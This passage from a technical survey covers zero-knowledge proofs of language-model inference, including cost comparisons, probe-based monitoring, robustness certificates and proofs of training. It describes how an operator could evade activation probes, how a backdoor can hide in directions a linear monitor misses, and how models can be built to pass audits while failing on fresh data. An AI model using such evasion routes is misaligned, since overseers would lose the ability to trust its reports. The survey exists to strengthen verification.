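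Recursion also puts a copy of the hash function inside the program being proved, which is one of the things the attack by Khovratovich and colleagues relies on. A recursive verifier written in good faith doesn't exploit this, but its security needs a separate argument. According to CryptoSlate's *Ethereum Foundation refocuses to security over speed*, the Foundation wants teams building proof systems for the Ethereum blockchain to provide a formal argument that their recursion is sound by the end of 2026, along with proofs of at most 300 kilobytes and 128 bits of provable security, meaning an error of about 2<sup>−128</sup>.

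### Who checks the verifier

Even a sound protocol can fail because of a mistake in its constraints or code. A single missing bound was enough for each of the wrap-around forgeries described earlier. To rule out such gaps in Sable, Solberg proves that no relation can wrap around and that each building block accepts exactly one output for each input. These proofs are on paper, and the software might not match them.

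FlashProve's developers used Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks mathematical proofs, to prove that the protocol is complete, sound and zero-knowledge. They also wrote a slow verifier in Lean. Pogorelec reports that Lean guarantees this verifier accepts only statements that the soundness theorem covers. A faster verifier in C++ is meant for everyday use. The two agreed on every test proof, which is good evidence but doesn't rule out a forged proof that only the C++ version would accept. A buying agent about to make an unusually large purchase could run both.

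Anthropic doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code describe the same system, so someone has to read the Lean statements and compare them with the other two. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) makes the more general point that the value of a Lean proof in cryptography depends heavily on the theorem's wording. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) recommends extra tests when an AI wrote the Lean code.

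The prover has not been formally verified. This can't help a supplier cheat, because acceptance depends on the verifier, but it can compromise an honest supplier's privacy, because zero knowledge depends on the prover. For example, if a bug made the prover use the same mask twice, each proof would still pass every check, but the proofs together could reveal information about the weights.

Other researchers are trying to verify the code itself. *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (2026) describes translating parts of two widely used proof libraries, Plonky3 and RISC Zero, into Lean. Two AI systems search for proofs that the code is correct, and Lean checks each proof they find.

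### If the prover is an expert cryptanalyst

All these guarantees assume that the prover can't solve certain mathematical problems. This assumption is less certain when the prover is a capable AI. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* reported that researchers using Claude Mythos Preview had significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and found a new attack on a shortened version of the AES cipher. Neither result affected systems in use.

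On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that their unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics, pose no immediate threat to the public, and don't affect the post-quantum standards from NIST, the US standards agency. The companies are withholding the methods. Johnson (2026) notes that nobody has officially named the affected standards or said whether the flaws weaken them or break them completely. Reports that RSA or elliptic-curve cryptography has been broken are speculation.

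The two families of proofs would suffer differently from such discoveries:

| | Hash-based proofs | Curve-based proofs |
|---|---|---|
| Examples | Sable, FlashProve | zkLLM |
| Main assumption | Nobody can find two inputs with the same hash | Nobody can find *s* from *G* and *sG* |
| Fiat–Shamir | Needs a hash function that behaves randomly | Needs the same |
| Large quantum computer | No known break | Would break them |

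The announcement gives some reason to prefer hash-based proofs. One of NIST's post-quantum standards is a signature scheme built entirely from standard hash functions, with SHA-256 among the options. If the standard is unaffected, SHA-256 presumably is too. Sable uses SHA-256 in its weight commitments. This reasoning doesn't cover BLAKE3 or FlashProve's BLAKE2b, although nothing in the announcement suggests a problem with either. Anthropic separately published papers on lattices, the mathematics behind other post-quantum schemes, but neither Sable nor FlashProve uses lattices.

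Willison (2026) quotes the cryptographer Matthew Green on a more extreme possibility, that AI might undermine all the hard problems behind public-key cryptography. Theorists use the name "Minicrypt" for a world that has secure ciphers and hash functions but no public-key cryptography. Hash-based proofs could still work in such a world, but curve-based proofs could not.

If the supplier's agent had a secret way to break the assumption, the buying agent couldn't tell its forged proofs from genuine ones. The risk to the supplier lasts longer, because clients can store proofs, and the weights would be permanently exposed if someone later found a way to remove the masks. Some curve-based commitments avoid this second risk because they hide their contents perfectly. Breaking the curve would allow forgeries but wouldn't reveal those contents.

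A capable prover would probably look for a missing constraint before trying to break a hash function. Hash functions such as SHA-256 are short and have survived decades of public attack, whereas the constraint system for a large model is long, new and known to only a few specialists. The buying agent can reduce this risk by requesting proofs from two independently written systems, since a forger would then need a flaw in each.

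The buying agent can also supply some of the randomness itself. If it sends a fresh random seed only after the prover has committed to its data, the prover can't prepare a forgery in advance, and a deadline limits how many variations the prover can try. *FlashProve-Next* has a mode that uses an outside seed and checks 153 samples instead of 315, but it also accepts a higher chance of error, about one in a million. A proof that uses the buying agent's own seed would convince only that agent, as in the game with the coloured balls. A seed from a public source that neither agent controls would let others rely on the proof too.

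## What current systems prove and what it costs

In November 2026, two published systems could prove inference by large language models within minutes on a single graphics processor. FlashProve proves a model with 400 billion weights and keeps them hidden, but it checks little of the reply. Sable checks the whole reply for three models with about 30 billion weights each, but it exposes the weights. The buying agent would need a proof that covers the whole reply and keeps the weights hidden.

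### Earlier systems

In 2024, zkLLM extended these proofs to models with 13 billion weights while keeping the weights hidden. According to Solberg, its largest reported run took 803 seconds on an Nvidia A100 to prove Llama 2 13B's computation on a 2,048-token text, after a one-time commitment that took another 986 seconds.

zkGPT followed in 2025 with a much smaller target. It proves GPT-2, which has 124 million weights, in 21.8 seconds on a 16-core processor. Its developers report 15.8 seconds for zkLLM on the same model but don't say how many tokens the text had, so neither figure yields a cost per token.

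*DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026), from the company Lagrange Labs and several universities, aims to verify language-model inference from end to end. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026), from a separate group, reports that a *DeepProve* proof took 104 seconds for GPT-2 Small, 222 for GPT-2 Medium and 526 for GPT-2 Large, using 16-bit weights and activations, a 16-token text and 32 processor threads.

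Those times would be misleading for longer texts. Going from 4 tokens to 32 multiplied the proving time by only about 1.8. If the time consists of a fixed part plus an equal amount for each token, about two thirds of the time at 16 tokens is fixed, so a longer text would take less time per token.

noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* cites a 2025 preprint's figure of 150 seconds per token for proving Llama 3 8B inference on one processor core, but doesn't describe the experimental setup. At that rate, proving a thousand tokens would take almost two days, which is far too slow for everyday use.

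*Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) presents ZK-DeepSeek, a version of the DeepSeek model built for recursion. Its final proof is the same size no matter how large the computation is, and the system needs no setup ceremony. NanoZK proves each layer separately, which could let several machines work at once but gives the verifier more proofs to check.

On 11 August 2026, the company Attestable announced $20 million in seed funding and said it had made zero-knowledge proofs of inference practical. According to noze, the company's technical post describes two limitations as temporary: a window of 16,000 tokens and matrix multiplication in whole numbers. Attestable measured its results on one H100, Nvidia's data-centre processor, and labels them alpha.

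### FlashProve

Anthropic developed FlashProve with researchers from EPFL, MIT and StarkWare, and tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, a mixture-of-experts model with 400.7 billion weights. Each token uses about 16 billion of them. The prover computes only with the weights in use and loads them from main memory one layer at a time. According to Razzaq, it therefore runs on one H100 with 80 gigabytes of memory, plus 24 processor cores and about 290 gigabytes of main memory.

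A proof covers a window *x* of at most 1,024 tokens. By default, it shows that

*C* is a commitment to *W*, and *y* is the highest-scoring next token in *F*(*W*, *x*).

Here *F* is the integer version of the model, and *y* is a single token. The proof covers the computation over the whole window, but it doesn't show that the model wrote any of the text in it.

A proof of one token is weak evidence that the committed model wrote the whole reply. Suppose the supplier's operator answers with a cheaper model that picks the same token as the committed model at 80% of positions. If the buying agent asks for a proof of one token, chosen at random from the reply, the operator can provide it four times out of five. If the agent asks for ten and the agreements are independent, the operator can provide all of them only about one time in nine, but ten proofs take ten times as much computation to make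 and check.

Solberg describes an optional policy that checks every token of a stored reply against a looser criterion than being the model's top choice. Because FlashProve doesn't check sampling, the supplier's operator could still ask the model about defects fifty times and send the most reassuring answer. The proof would pass as long as every token in that answer met the looser criterion.

The operator could also shorten a reply. Suppose the model writes, "We know of no defect in these pumps, apart from a seal that fails above 80 degrees." If the operator deletes everything after "pumps", the rest still passes verification as a shorter reply. A buyer can reduce this risk by asking for answers in a fixed form that ends with an agreed phrase, since a reply without it would be visibly incomplete.

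Proving is much more efficient in batches. A single window takes about 59 seconds, at 17 tokens per second, while a batch of 24 takes about 221 seconds, at 111 tokens per second. A supplier with one urgent request would have to choose between a proof in about one minute and a proof in about four minutes that uses about a sixth of the processor time per window. Razzaq also reports 123 tokens per second for 64 windows, but according to FlashProve's own performance guide, that setting is unreliable on cards with 80 gigabytes.

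### Sable

A Sable proof covers every token of the reply, the rule for when the reply ends and, if the model samples, the random choices. Solberg found that checking the sampling added only 304 lookups to a proof that already needed about 108 billion, and that any difference in proving time was within the normal variation between runs.

The cheats that FlashProve misses would therefore fail. The operator can still influence the sampling only by refusing requests until the client sends a random number that leads to a convenient seed. The client can guard against this by counting refusals.

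The client must also see the full text the model read, including any system prompt the operator put before the conversation. Sable's verifier rejects a proof if the beginning of that text is hidden. In the pump sale, the supplier would have to show its agent's private instructions to the customer.

Sable proves 4,096 tokens of Qwen2.5-32B in 92.5 seconds on one RTX PRO 6000, a workstation Nvidia processor with 96 gigabytes of memory. Solberg used prompts of random tokens followed by 16 generated ones. Random tokens are a fair test because the prover does the same work whatever the text is, and a prompt from Wikipedia took 92.3 seconds. The division between prompt and reply also has little effect on proving time.

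The measurement leaves out some preparation. The provider commits to the weights beforehand. The software must also compile its routines once on each machine, which takes about 24 minutes. The first proof after a restart takes about 103 seconds.

At a public rental price of $2.50 per hour, proving a 4,096-token text costs 6.4 cents. Proving four such texts together costs 4.4 cents each, and proving one 16,384-token text costs 28 cents. The verifier of a combined proof must see every text in it, so a provider can't combine different customers' requests to get the lower price.

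This processor runs out of memory on longer texts. It did so when Solberg tried a text of 32,000 tokens and a batch of eight texts of 4,096 tokens each. An agent that keeps a long negotiation, a contract and several product sheets in its context could exceed the memory limit.

In the pump sale, Sable's larger problem is that its proofs gradually expose the model's weights, so it suits only open models. FlashProve could work for a supplier with a secret model, but only for exchanges of up to 1,024 tokens, or about two pages of text.

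### Comparing the costs

To compare proofs of different models, Solberg divides proving time by the number of tokens and by the number of weights each token uses. The result is a few picoseconds (ps, trillionths of a second) for efficient systems. The table shows the same calculation for DeepProve and for FlashProve's single window.

| System and model | Tokens | Hardware | Proving time | Time per token | Per weight and token |
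|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProve, GPT-2 Small | 16 | 32 processor threads | 104 s | 6.5 s | 53,000 ps |
| zkLLM, Llama 2 13B | 2,048 | A100 | 803 s | 392 ms | 30.2 ps |
| FlashProve, Llama 4 Maverick | 1,024 | H100 | 59 s | 57 ms | 3.6 ps |
| FlashProve, Llama 4 Maverick | 24 × 1,024 | H100 | 221 s | 9.0 ms | 0.56 ps |
| Sable, Qwen2.5-32B | 4,096 | RTX PRO 6000 | 92.5 s | 22.6 ms | 0.69 ps |
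| Sable, Qwen2.5-32B | 4 × 4,096 | RTX PRO 6000 | 253 s | 15.4 ms | 0.48 ps |
| Sable, Qwen2.5-32B | 16,384 | RTX PRO 6000 | 398 s | 24.3 ms | 0.75 ps |
| Sable, Qwen3-30B-A3B | 4,096 | RTX PRO 6000 | 84.7 s | 20.7 ms | 6.3 ps |
| Sable, Qwen3-30B-A3B | 4 × 4,096 | RTX PRO 6000 | 182 s | 11.1 ms | 3.4 ps |

Per weight and token, Sable is 40 to 64 times faster on Qwen2.5-32B than zkLLM was on Llama 2. Part of the speedup comes from better hardware, since Sable's processor has 3.5 times as many arithmetic cores as zkLLM's A100 and runs them faster. zkLLM also hides the weights, which Sable does not. The gap between Sable and DeepProve is enormous, but Sable ran on graphics processors with long texts, while DeepProve ran on ordinary processors with a 16-token text, where fixed overhead takes up most of the time.

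FlashProve and Sable ran on processors that Solberg estimates are about equally fast at this kind of work, but their ranking depends on which measurements are compared. With a full batch, FlashProve takes slightly less proving time per weight and token than Sable does on a single text. With one window, it takes about five times as long as Sable.

The choice of divisor matters just as much for a mixture of experts. Qwen3-30B-A3B uses only 3.3 billion of its 30.5 billion weights for each token, and dividing by that count gives it the longest proving time per weight of Sable's models. Dividing by all the weights instead gives 0.68 ps for the 4,096-token proof, nearly the same as for Qwen2.5-32B, and 0.02 ps for FlashProve's full batch. Neither count is quite right, because the multiplications depend on the weights in use, Sable's commitment covers all the weights, and attention doesn't depend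 on either count. The time per token is more useful to a client who wants to know how long a reply will take to prove.

This comparison favours FlashProve on context length, because attention is a small part of the work at its 1,024 tokens and about half of it at Sable's 16,384. But FlashProve's times already include the time needed for zero knowledge, which hides the weights. Sable would have to add that time, so leaving it out favours Sable.

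The largest difference is in what counts as a token. All the figures above count the tokens that the model read, most of which may belong to the prompt. Under FlashProve's default policy, a full batch checks 24 output tokens in 221 seconds, or one every 9.2 seconds. A Sable proof for 4,096 tokens checks all the output tokens among them. In Solberg's tests there were 16, so the rate was one every 5.8 seconds. If the model had generated 1,000 of the 4,096, the rate would be about eleven per second.

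### The overhead depends on the baseline

Developers often report prover overhead, which is the proving time divided by the time to run the model. Solberg gives an overhead of 41 to 50 for Qwen2.5-32B, and FlashProve's developers measured 72 to 94, but the two ranges use different baselines.

Solberg's baseline is the software that runs Sable's own integer model. It takes 1.86 seconds to read a prompt of about 4,000 tokens and write 16 more, so a 92.5-second proof takes 50 times as long. The ordinary 8-bit floating-point version does the same work in about 1.06 seconds, so the same proof takes about 90 times as long as that version.

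Solberg reports an overhead of only 17 for Qwen3-30B-A3B. The figure is low mainly because Sable's serving software generates text slowly with this model, at about five tokens per second, so it does not necessarily mean that mixtures of experts are easy to prove. Compared only with the time to read the prompt, the overhead is 41.

FlashProve's developers compared their prover with vLLM, a widely used serving program, running the model on eight H100s. Song specifies that the comparison uses prefill, the stage in which a model processes a whole text in one pass. A model processes text much faster than it generates it, so a comparison with the time to generate a long reply would give a lower ratio. The figures are per processor, so proving everything that the eight H100s could process in prefill at full speed would require another 576 to 752 H100s running FlashProve.

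The length of the reply can change the overhead more than the choice of proof system does. For a prompt of 4,096 tokens and a reply of 512, the proof would take about 104 seconds at Sable's usual rate per token. Serving this request by itself takes about 20 seconds, because the model writes the reply one token at a time, so the overhead is about five times. If the server handles 32 such requests together, the proof for each one is the same, but each request takes up only 2.4 seconds of the processor's time, and the overhead rises to 43 times.

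For a provider with many customers, the higher ratio is the relevant one, since every processor that makes proofs could be serving requests instead. The buying agent cares about the price of proving the replies that matter to it. If the supplier ran an open model with Sable, proving a negotiation of twenty replies, each with 4,096 tokens in total, would cost about 1.28 dollars. Each reply needs its own proof, because a proof treats all earlier messages as part of the prompt. The agent could instead ask for a proof of only the reply about defects, which would cost 6.4 cents.

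### What the verifier pays

The buying agent has to download each proof and check it. These are the costs on a single processor core:

| Proof | Size | Checking time |
|---|---|---|
| FlashProve, 1,024 tokens | 18.8 MB | 21 s |
| Sable, Qwen3-30B-A3B, 4,096 tokens | 111 MB | 20 s |
| Sable, Qwen2.5-32B, 4,096 tokens | 141 MB | 19 s |
| Sable, Qwen2.5-32B, 16,384 tokens | 362 MB | 40 s |
| Sable, Qwen3-32B, 16,384 tokens | 500 MB | 56 s |

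A FlashProve client also downloads 6.5 megabytes once for each commitment. Over a connection of 100 megabits per second, a FlashProve proof takes 1.5 seconds to arrive, and the two Qwen2.5-32B proofs take 11 and 29 seconds. zkLLM's much smaller proofs would arrive almost immediately.

Sable's verifier takes 19 seconds to check a reply that the model produced in 1.86 seconds. The model carried out roughly 130 trillion multiplications on a powerful graphics processor, while the verifier performs about 11 million in its large field, besides the hashing. Most of the verifier's time goes to slow, interpreted code that handles more than a million messages in the proof. Solberg expects a fully compiled verifier to need only a few seconds.

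Checking a longer text takes relatively little extra work. When the text grows from 4,096 to 16,384 tokens, Sable's prover commits to more than five times as much data, while the verifier does about twice as much hashing and 50% more multiplications.

Additional cores speed up FlashProve's verifier only slightly. Pogorelec reports that verification takes 17 seconds with 24 threads and 21 seconds with one, so an agent with many peers would do better to check a different proof on each core. One core could check about 4,100 FlashProve proofs a day, and storing them all as evidence would take 77 gigabytes. The same core could check about 4,600 of Sable's proofs for 4,096 tokens of Qwen2.5-32B in a day, but storing those would take 650 gigabytes.

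A hostile peer could try to waste this capacity by sending invalid proofs. Sable's verifier rejects many of these early because it first compares the statement and the commitments with the public registry. But a proof that is wrong only at the end takes as much computation to check as a valid one, and a peer could make one by altering the last part of a valid proof. The buying agent could limit the damage by refusing further proofs from a peer after one fails.

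Delay will often matter more than the price. For a single request, proving, downloading and checking take about 80 seconds with FlashProve and two minutes with Sable. The agents could still negotiate at full speed using unproved replies, with the buyer withholding payment until the proofs arrive and pass.

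## Proving a property of activations, of a whole model or of its training

An inference proof shows the buying agent which model replied, but harmful weights can satisfy it, and so can the computationally trivial weights that *Hollow-LLM Attack* (2026) describes. So the buying agent might also ask for a proof about the activations behind the reply, the model's behaviour on other inputs, or its training.

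### Proving what a probe reads

In an exact integer model, a proof of the whole forward pass already determines the activations, although the verifier never sees them. Some provers, including Sable's and the one by Liang and colleagues, also commit to each layer's activations, and *NanoZK* includes such commitments in each layer's proof. An additional statement about the activations can refer to these commitments.

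The simplest probe is linear. It multiplies each activation by its own weight, sums the products and adds a constant, which gives the score *w*·*h* + *b*. In Qwen2.5-32B, *h* would be the 5,120 numbers that one layer outputs for one token. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes how researchers turned probes from a diagnostic tool into safety monitors. It cites work in which probes detected deceptive intent, often earlier and more efficiently than classifiers that read the text. No proof can settle whether a low score indicates honesty.

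Let *C* be the commitment to the model's weights *W*, and *P* a commitment to the probe. The supplier's operator would prove that

*C* is a commitment to *W*, *P* is a commitment to *w* and *b*, and *w*·*h* + *b* < *t*,

where *h* is the output of layer 40 for the last token when the committed model reads the text. The buying agent knows the two commitments and the threshold *t*, but sees neither *w* nor *h*.

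Suppose there are only four activations, *h* = (3, −1, 4, 2), with probe weights *w* = (2, 5, −1, 1), *b* = 3 and a threshold of 10. The proof adds three steps to the proof of the forward pass:

1. The prover computes the score, 6 − 5 − 4 + 2 + 3 = 2, and commits to it.
2. A sumcheck shows that the committed score equals the sum. It ends with one value of *w*'s extension and one of *h*'s, and the prover proves both against the commitments.
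3. A whole number is below 10 if 9 minus that number is not negative. The prover uses a lookup to show that 9 − 2 = 7 is in a table of the allowed differences.

If scores can range from −30 to 30, the difference in the last step ranges from −21 to 39, so the table lists the numbers from 0 to 39. A score of 12 would give −3, which is 94 modulo 97 and so is not in the table. With masks like those described earlier, the buying agent learns only that the score is below 10.

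Many probes convert the score *z* into a probability with the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + *e*<sup>−*z*</sup>). The prover can skip this step because the sigmoid always rises with *z*. The probability is below 0.1 exactly when the score is below about −2.2.

The two agents might prefer to count how many tokens in a reply exceeded the threshold, in which case the result of each comparison has to stay secret. *ZKBoost* (2026), a system for proving the training of decision trees, keeps the result secret by splitting the difference between two numbers into digits and proving its sign. With 16-bit digits, comparing two 32-bit numbers takes two lookups, five committed values and three multiplications.

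Sable's layers pass 24-bit activations to each other. With 8-bit probe weights, the largest possible score would be about 5.5 trillion, more than 2,500 times Sable's prime. The probe could instead read the 8-bit version of the row that the model prepares before multiplying by weights, which would keep the score below 83 million. Because the model divides each row by a power of two specific to that row, the prover would have to scale the threshold to match.

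A probe adds very little work. On Qwen2.5-32B, a linear probe adds 5,120 multiplications per token to the roughly 32 billion the model already performs, or about one for every six million. A threshold check on each of 4,096 tokens would add about 8,000 lookups to Sable's 108 billion. More elaborate probes, such as those that combine tokens with an attention step, would require more computation, but still little compared with the model's.

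But the proof has to cover the whole forward pass. Song's sampled checks wouldn't be enough, because a provider could falsify almost half of the computation. Anchuri and colleagues also have the prover commit to every activation, but their test checks only the activations on a random path from an output back to the input. Either check could miss a false vector at layer 40, and the probe would then be run correctly on false data.

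### Who chooses the probe, and when

If the supplier could choose the probe, it could set every weight to zero, and the score would always be *b*. Less obviously, it could wait for the reply and then search through layers and probes for a combination that gives a low score. Someone other than the supplier therefore has to choose the probe, the layer and the threshold before the model replies.

A company that knew the probe before training finished could also train the model to pass it. But nobody can train a good probe without access to the model's activations. For a secret model, that leaves a party such as the independent laboratory, and the following order:

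1. The company commits to the weights.
2. The laboratory trains the probe on the committed integer model, chooses the layer and threshold, and publishes a commitment to all three.
3. The supplier's operator commits to any hidden prompt, and the two agents agree on a random seed.
4. The model replies, and the operator proves the score.

The third step is necessary because the operator needs *w* to make the proof. The operator can no longer change the weights, but it could reword the hidden prompt until the score falls, or generate many replies and send the one with the lowest score.

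Probes also pose a risk to the supplier. If the buying agent could request exact scores from 5,120 independent probes on the same activations, it could recover all the activations by solving linear equations. Malicious threshold checks could leak the supplier's lowest acceptable price one bit at a time, as the encrypted validator described earlier could. The operator should therefore accept only probes that the laboratory has approved, and limit how many a customer may use.

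Nobody appears to have published a system that proves a probe's reading on a language model. *ServeGuard* (Dahlem and Vieira, 2026) comes closest. It deals with adapters, which are small additions to the weights of an open model. A linear monitor covers only some directions in the activations, and one monitor considered in the paper misses 640 of GPT-2's 768 dimensions. A malicious adapter could use the missed dimensions to hide a backdoor, which is harmful behaviour that only a secret trigger sets off. In *ServeGuard*, the publisher builds the adapter so that it reads only the directions a public monitor covers, and proves this in zero knowledge. The proof takes 6.4 to 48 seconds to make and less than half a second to check. But it concerns the adapter's weights, not the activations on a particular input, and it assumes that the monitor covers the directions that matter.

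### Every input in a region

A probe reading describes one forward pass, but some useful claims concern inputs that nobody has tried. The best-studied of these claims is local robustness. A classifier is locally robust at an input *x*<sub>0</sub> if it gives the same answer for every input within a distance ε of *x*<sub>0</sub>. Testing can't establish this because there are too many such inputs to try.

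Interval analysis can prove that a classifier is robust by replacing each number in the computation with a range. Suppose a neuron computes 2*x* − 3*y* + 1, where *x* lies between 1 and 2 and *y* between 0 and 1. Then 2*x* lies between 2 and 4 and −3*y* between −3 and 0, so the output lies between 0 and 5. Repeating this through every layer gives a range that contains every output the network can give on those inputs, a property that *Floating-Point Neural Networks Are Provably Robust Universal Approximators* (2025) states formally. If the classifier's answer stays the same even in the worst case within that range, it is robust on those inputs.

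The ranges are often wider than necessary. If two neurons both output *x*, their difference is always 0, but interval analysis gives a range from −1 to 1. A more precise method called CROWN keeps each bound as a linear function of the input, so terms like these can cancel. Both methods can still fail to certify a robust network.

Rounding creates a more serious problem, because it can lead to a certificate for a network that is not robust. Suppose the certificate requires an upper bound of at most 0, and the true bound is 0.004. A system that rounds to two decimals records 0.00 and issues the certificate. The usual remedy is to round upper bounds up and lower bounds down, which gives 0.01 here. *Azkaban* (Baluta et al., 2026) points out that earlier zero-knowledge certificates overlooked this problem. They used methods that are correct for real numbers but ran them in finite fields, where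 fixed-point arithmetic loses more precision than usual. Azkaban's interval operations remain sound in a finite field. It works for feed-forward and convolutional networks and is up to 100 times faster than the previous best system for certifying individual fairness.

That earlier field started with very small models. FairProof, by Yadav, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues (2024), certifies that a secret model treats similar people alike, but it handles networks of only about 100 weights because its running time grows exponentially with the number of neurons. *Certified but Private*, by Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues (2026), presents PANDA, a system that handles models with up to 2.9 million weights. For an image classifier of that size, proving local robustness took 226 seconds on one processor core, and checking the proof took about 10 seconds.

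Much of PANDA's speed comes from separating the search for bounds from the proof. CROWN finds straight lines above and below each activation function, which takes many attempts. PANDA's prover does this outside the proof and then proves only that the lines are valid. For an S-shaped function such as the sigmoid, this requires checking at most four points for each line: the two ends of the range and the two places where the curve has the same slope as the line. The gap between line and curve can be smallest only at these points.

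PANDA's guarantee has the weakness that Azkaban removes. In tests on the image classifiers, PANDA's bounds differed from CROWN's by up to 6.3%, and Zhong and colleagues state that they haven't proved that its rounding is sound. The version they timed also doesn't hide the weights, although they expect hiding them to increase the proving time by only a small factor.

Language models are far beyond this range. CROWN's running time grows with the square of the number of layers and the cube of their width. Going from PANDA's 4 layers of 1,024 neurons to 64 layers of 27,648, the width of Qwen2.5-32B's MLPs, would multiply the running time by about five million, without counting attention. The bounds also loosen with depth, so the result might be useless.

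It is also unclear which region to certify. A small change to every pixel leaves an image recognisable, but text has no equally natural notion of a small change. In *Beyond Red-Teaming*, Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) avoided both problems by analysing only the last step of a guardrail classifier, a model that flags harmful text. This step is a linear formula followed by a sigmoid, like the probe above. They collected the final activations for 10,000 toxic texts, drew boxes around them, and checked whether the classifier would flag every point in a box.

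The lowest score in a box is easy to find, because each activation can be set separately to whichever end of its range gives the lower product with its weight. If *w* = (2, −1) and *b* = 1, and the first activation lies between 1 and 3 and the second between 0 and 4, the lowest score is 2 × 1 − 1 × 4 + 1 = −1. Kezins and colleagues applied this test to classifiers built on BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B. Every box they tried contained points the classifier would have let through.

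This doesn't necessarily mean that harmful texts get past these classifiers, since a box in thousands of dimensions is mostly empty and there may be no text that produces those points. The researchers couldn't turn such points back into prompts. They also tried a looser test, which fits bell-shaped distributions to the toxic activations and calculates what share of those distributions the classifier catches. The share was 90% for GPT-2, 80% for Llama and 55% for BERT.

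Kezins and colleagues used no cryptography, but a prover could add their box test to a proof with little extra computation, since it needs only one comparison per activation and a sum. The buying agent would then know how a secret classifier treats every point in the box, but not whether all harmful texts produce activations inside it. A single box around Llama's activations contained those of only 23% of new toxic texts.

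### Scores on a test set

For a large model, it is more practical to prove a result on a finite set of examples. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) proposes this for benchmark results that a company reports about a private model. The company proves that the committed model gave each answer, and then that the reported score follows from those answers.

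The main expense is making an inference proof for each question. At Sable's rate for batches of four, proving 1,000 texts of 4,096 tokens would take one GPU about 17.6 hours and cost about $44. The laboratory would pay this once, whereas proving replies requires a new proof for each one. If the model is secret, the prover would need a system that also hides the weights.

zkLLMPoT is one design for this. The auditor chooses the measure, which could be the model's average prediction error, the difference in error between two groups of texts, or a score on prompts that the model ought to refuse. Liang and colleagues estimate that a proof for a 13-billion-weight model on 512 tokens would take 131 seconds, plus a one-time commitment to the weights. Checking it would take less than half a second. A model with 104 times as many weights needs only about 8.3 times as long to prove, because at small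 sizes other operations take up most of the time.

Fairness claims can be proved in a similar way. *ZK-SR117* (2026) proves the difference between two groups' approval rates in a lending model. It splits 32,768 loan records into 32 chunks, proves each one and combines the results. The proved difference was 6.2 percentage points, compared with 6.5 for all 102,477 available records. This error comes from using a sample, so cryptography cannot remove it. With a quarter as many records, the 95% confidence interval would run from 3.9 to 9.1 points.

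#### When the provider can anticipate the questions

All of these proofs can be correct and still mislead. In *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) built models that passed an audit with over 99% accuracy but scored below 30% on fresh examples from the same source. The proofs were sound and the commitments held, but the provider had seen the audit data before committing to the model.

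A proof of honest training wouldn't have stopped this attack, because the provider follows the declared training procedure exactly. It forges the training data so that the resulting model does well on the audit examples and badly elsewhere. Simple statistical comparisons between the training data and the audit data didn't reveal the forgery. Luck and colleagues examined nine published certification schemes, covering accuracy, fairness and privacy, and found six of them at least partly vulnerable. Three of the six were vulnerable only if the audit used public data, a practice their designers had suggested.

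The remedy is to make the test data independent of the model and its training data. The provider has to commit first, and the auditor then draws fresh examples. zkLLMPoT already uses this order. If the laboratory has published its honesty questions, or used them on an earlier version of the supplier's model, it needs new ones for the next version.

Even fresh data only support conclusions about their source, and a model could still lie whenever a conversation mentions a particular pump. *Secure and Confidential Certificates of Online Fairness* (2025) partly addresses this by testing a model's fairness on the requests it receives in use, rather than on a fixed set. A similar scheme for honesty would need someone to judge which replies were true.

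#### Checking a long list of results

The auditor doesn't have to verify every answer. Suppose the supplier claims that its model gives a dishonest answer to 1% of prompts, and the buying agent wants to reject the claim if the real figure is 6%. Couteau, Melissaris and Paris (2026), in *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation*, discuss a simple protocol for such claims:

1. After the provider has committed to the model, the verifier draws 400 random prompts.
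2. The provider runs all of them and reports which answers were dishonest.
3. The verifier checks that the list agrees with the claimed 1%.
4. The verifier picks 60 entries at random and checks them itself.

If the real figure is 6%, about 24 of the 400 answers will be dishonest. To report only 4, the provider has to falsify about 20 entries, and the chance that all 60 checks miss them is less than 4%. In general, if *g* is the gap between an acceptable rate and an unacceptable one, the provider needs on the order of 1/*g*<sup>2</sup> evaluations and the verifier only on the order of 1/*g*. Couteau and colleagues prove that no protocol can do fundamentally better, and design one that also reduces communication.

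The buying agent can't run a secret model, but it could ask for an inference proof for each of the 60 entries it picks, rather than for all 400. The provider must fix the whole list before it learns which entries the buying agent will check.

Someone also has to decide whether an answer is dishonest, and two judges won't always agree. Couteau and colleagues' protocols for this case work when the gap is more than twice the average disagreement. With a gap of five percentage points, they work if the judges disagree by less than two and a half points on average. That much agreement may be difficult to reach for a property as vague as honesty.

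### How the company trained the model

The buying agent may want to know whether anyone trained the supplier's model to deceive customers. A test score can't show this. For instance, zkLLMPoT is presented as a proof of training, but it proves only how the finished model performs, not how it was trained.

Training consists of many small steps. In each, the training program runs the model on a batch of examples, works backwards through the layers to find how each weight affected the error, and adjusts the weights. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) explains that a full proof has to cover all three parts of every step, but a prover can fold the proofs of the steps into one certificate for the whole run.

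The cost is still very high. Liang and colleagues compare the published figures:

| System | Model | Weights | Proving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaizen | Image classifier | 10.1 million | 882 seconds per step |
| ZKAudit | Image classifier | 3.5 million | 328 seconds per step |
| DPproof | Logistic regression | 41,000 | 100 hours for the run |

DPproof shows that training protected individuals' data by limiting each example's influence and adding the declared amount of noise. At Kaizen's rate, proving a training run of 100,000 steps would take about 2.8 years. For a language model, proving the forward passes alone would take one GPU almost 500 years for a trillion tokens of training text, at Sable's best rate for Qwen2.5-32B.

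Fine-tuning, which adapts an existing model with much less data, is a more realistic target. *VeriLoRA* (2025) presents a zero-knowledge proof for LoRA, a method that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small adapter. For a table of 5,120 by 5,120 weights, or about 26 million, an adapter of rank 16 has only about 164,000. This makes the updates much easier to prove, but the forward and backward passes still go through the whole model.

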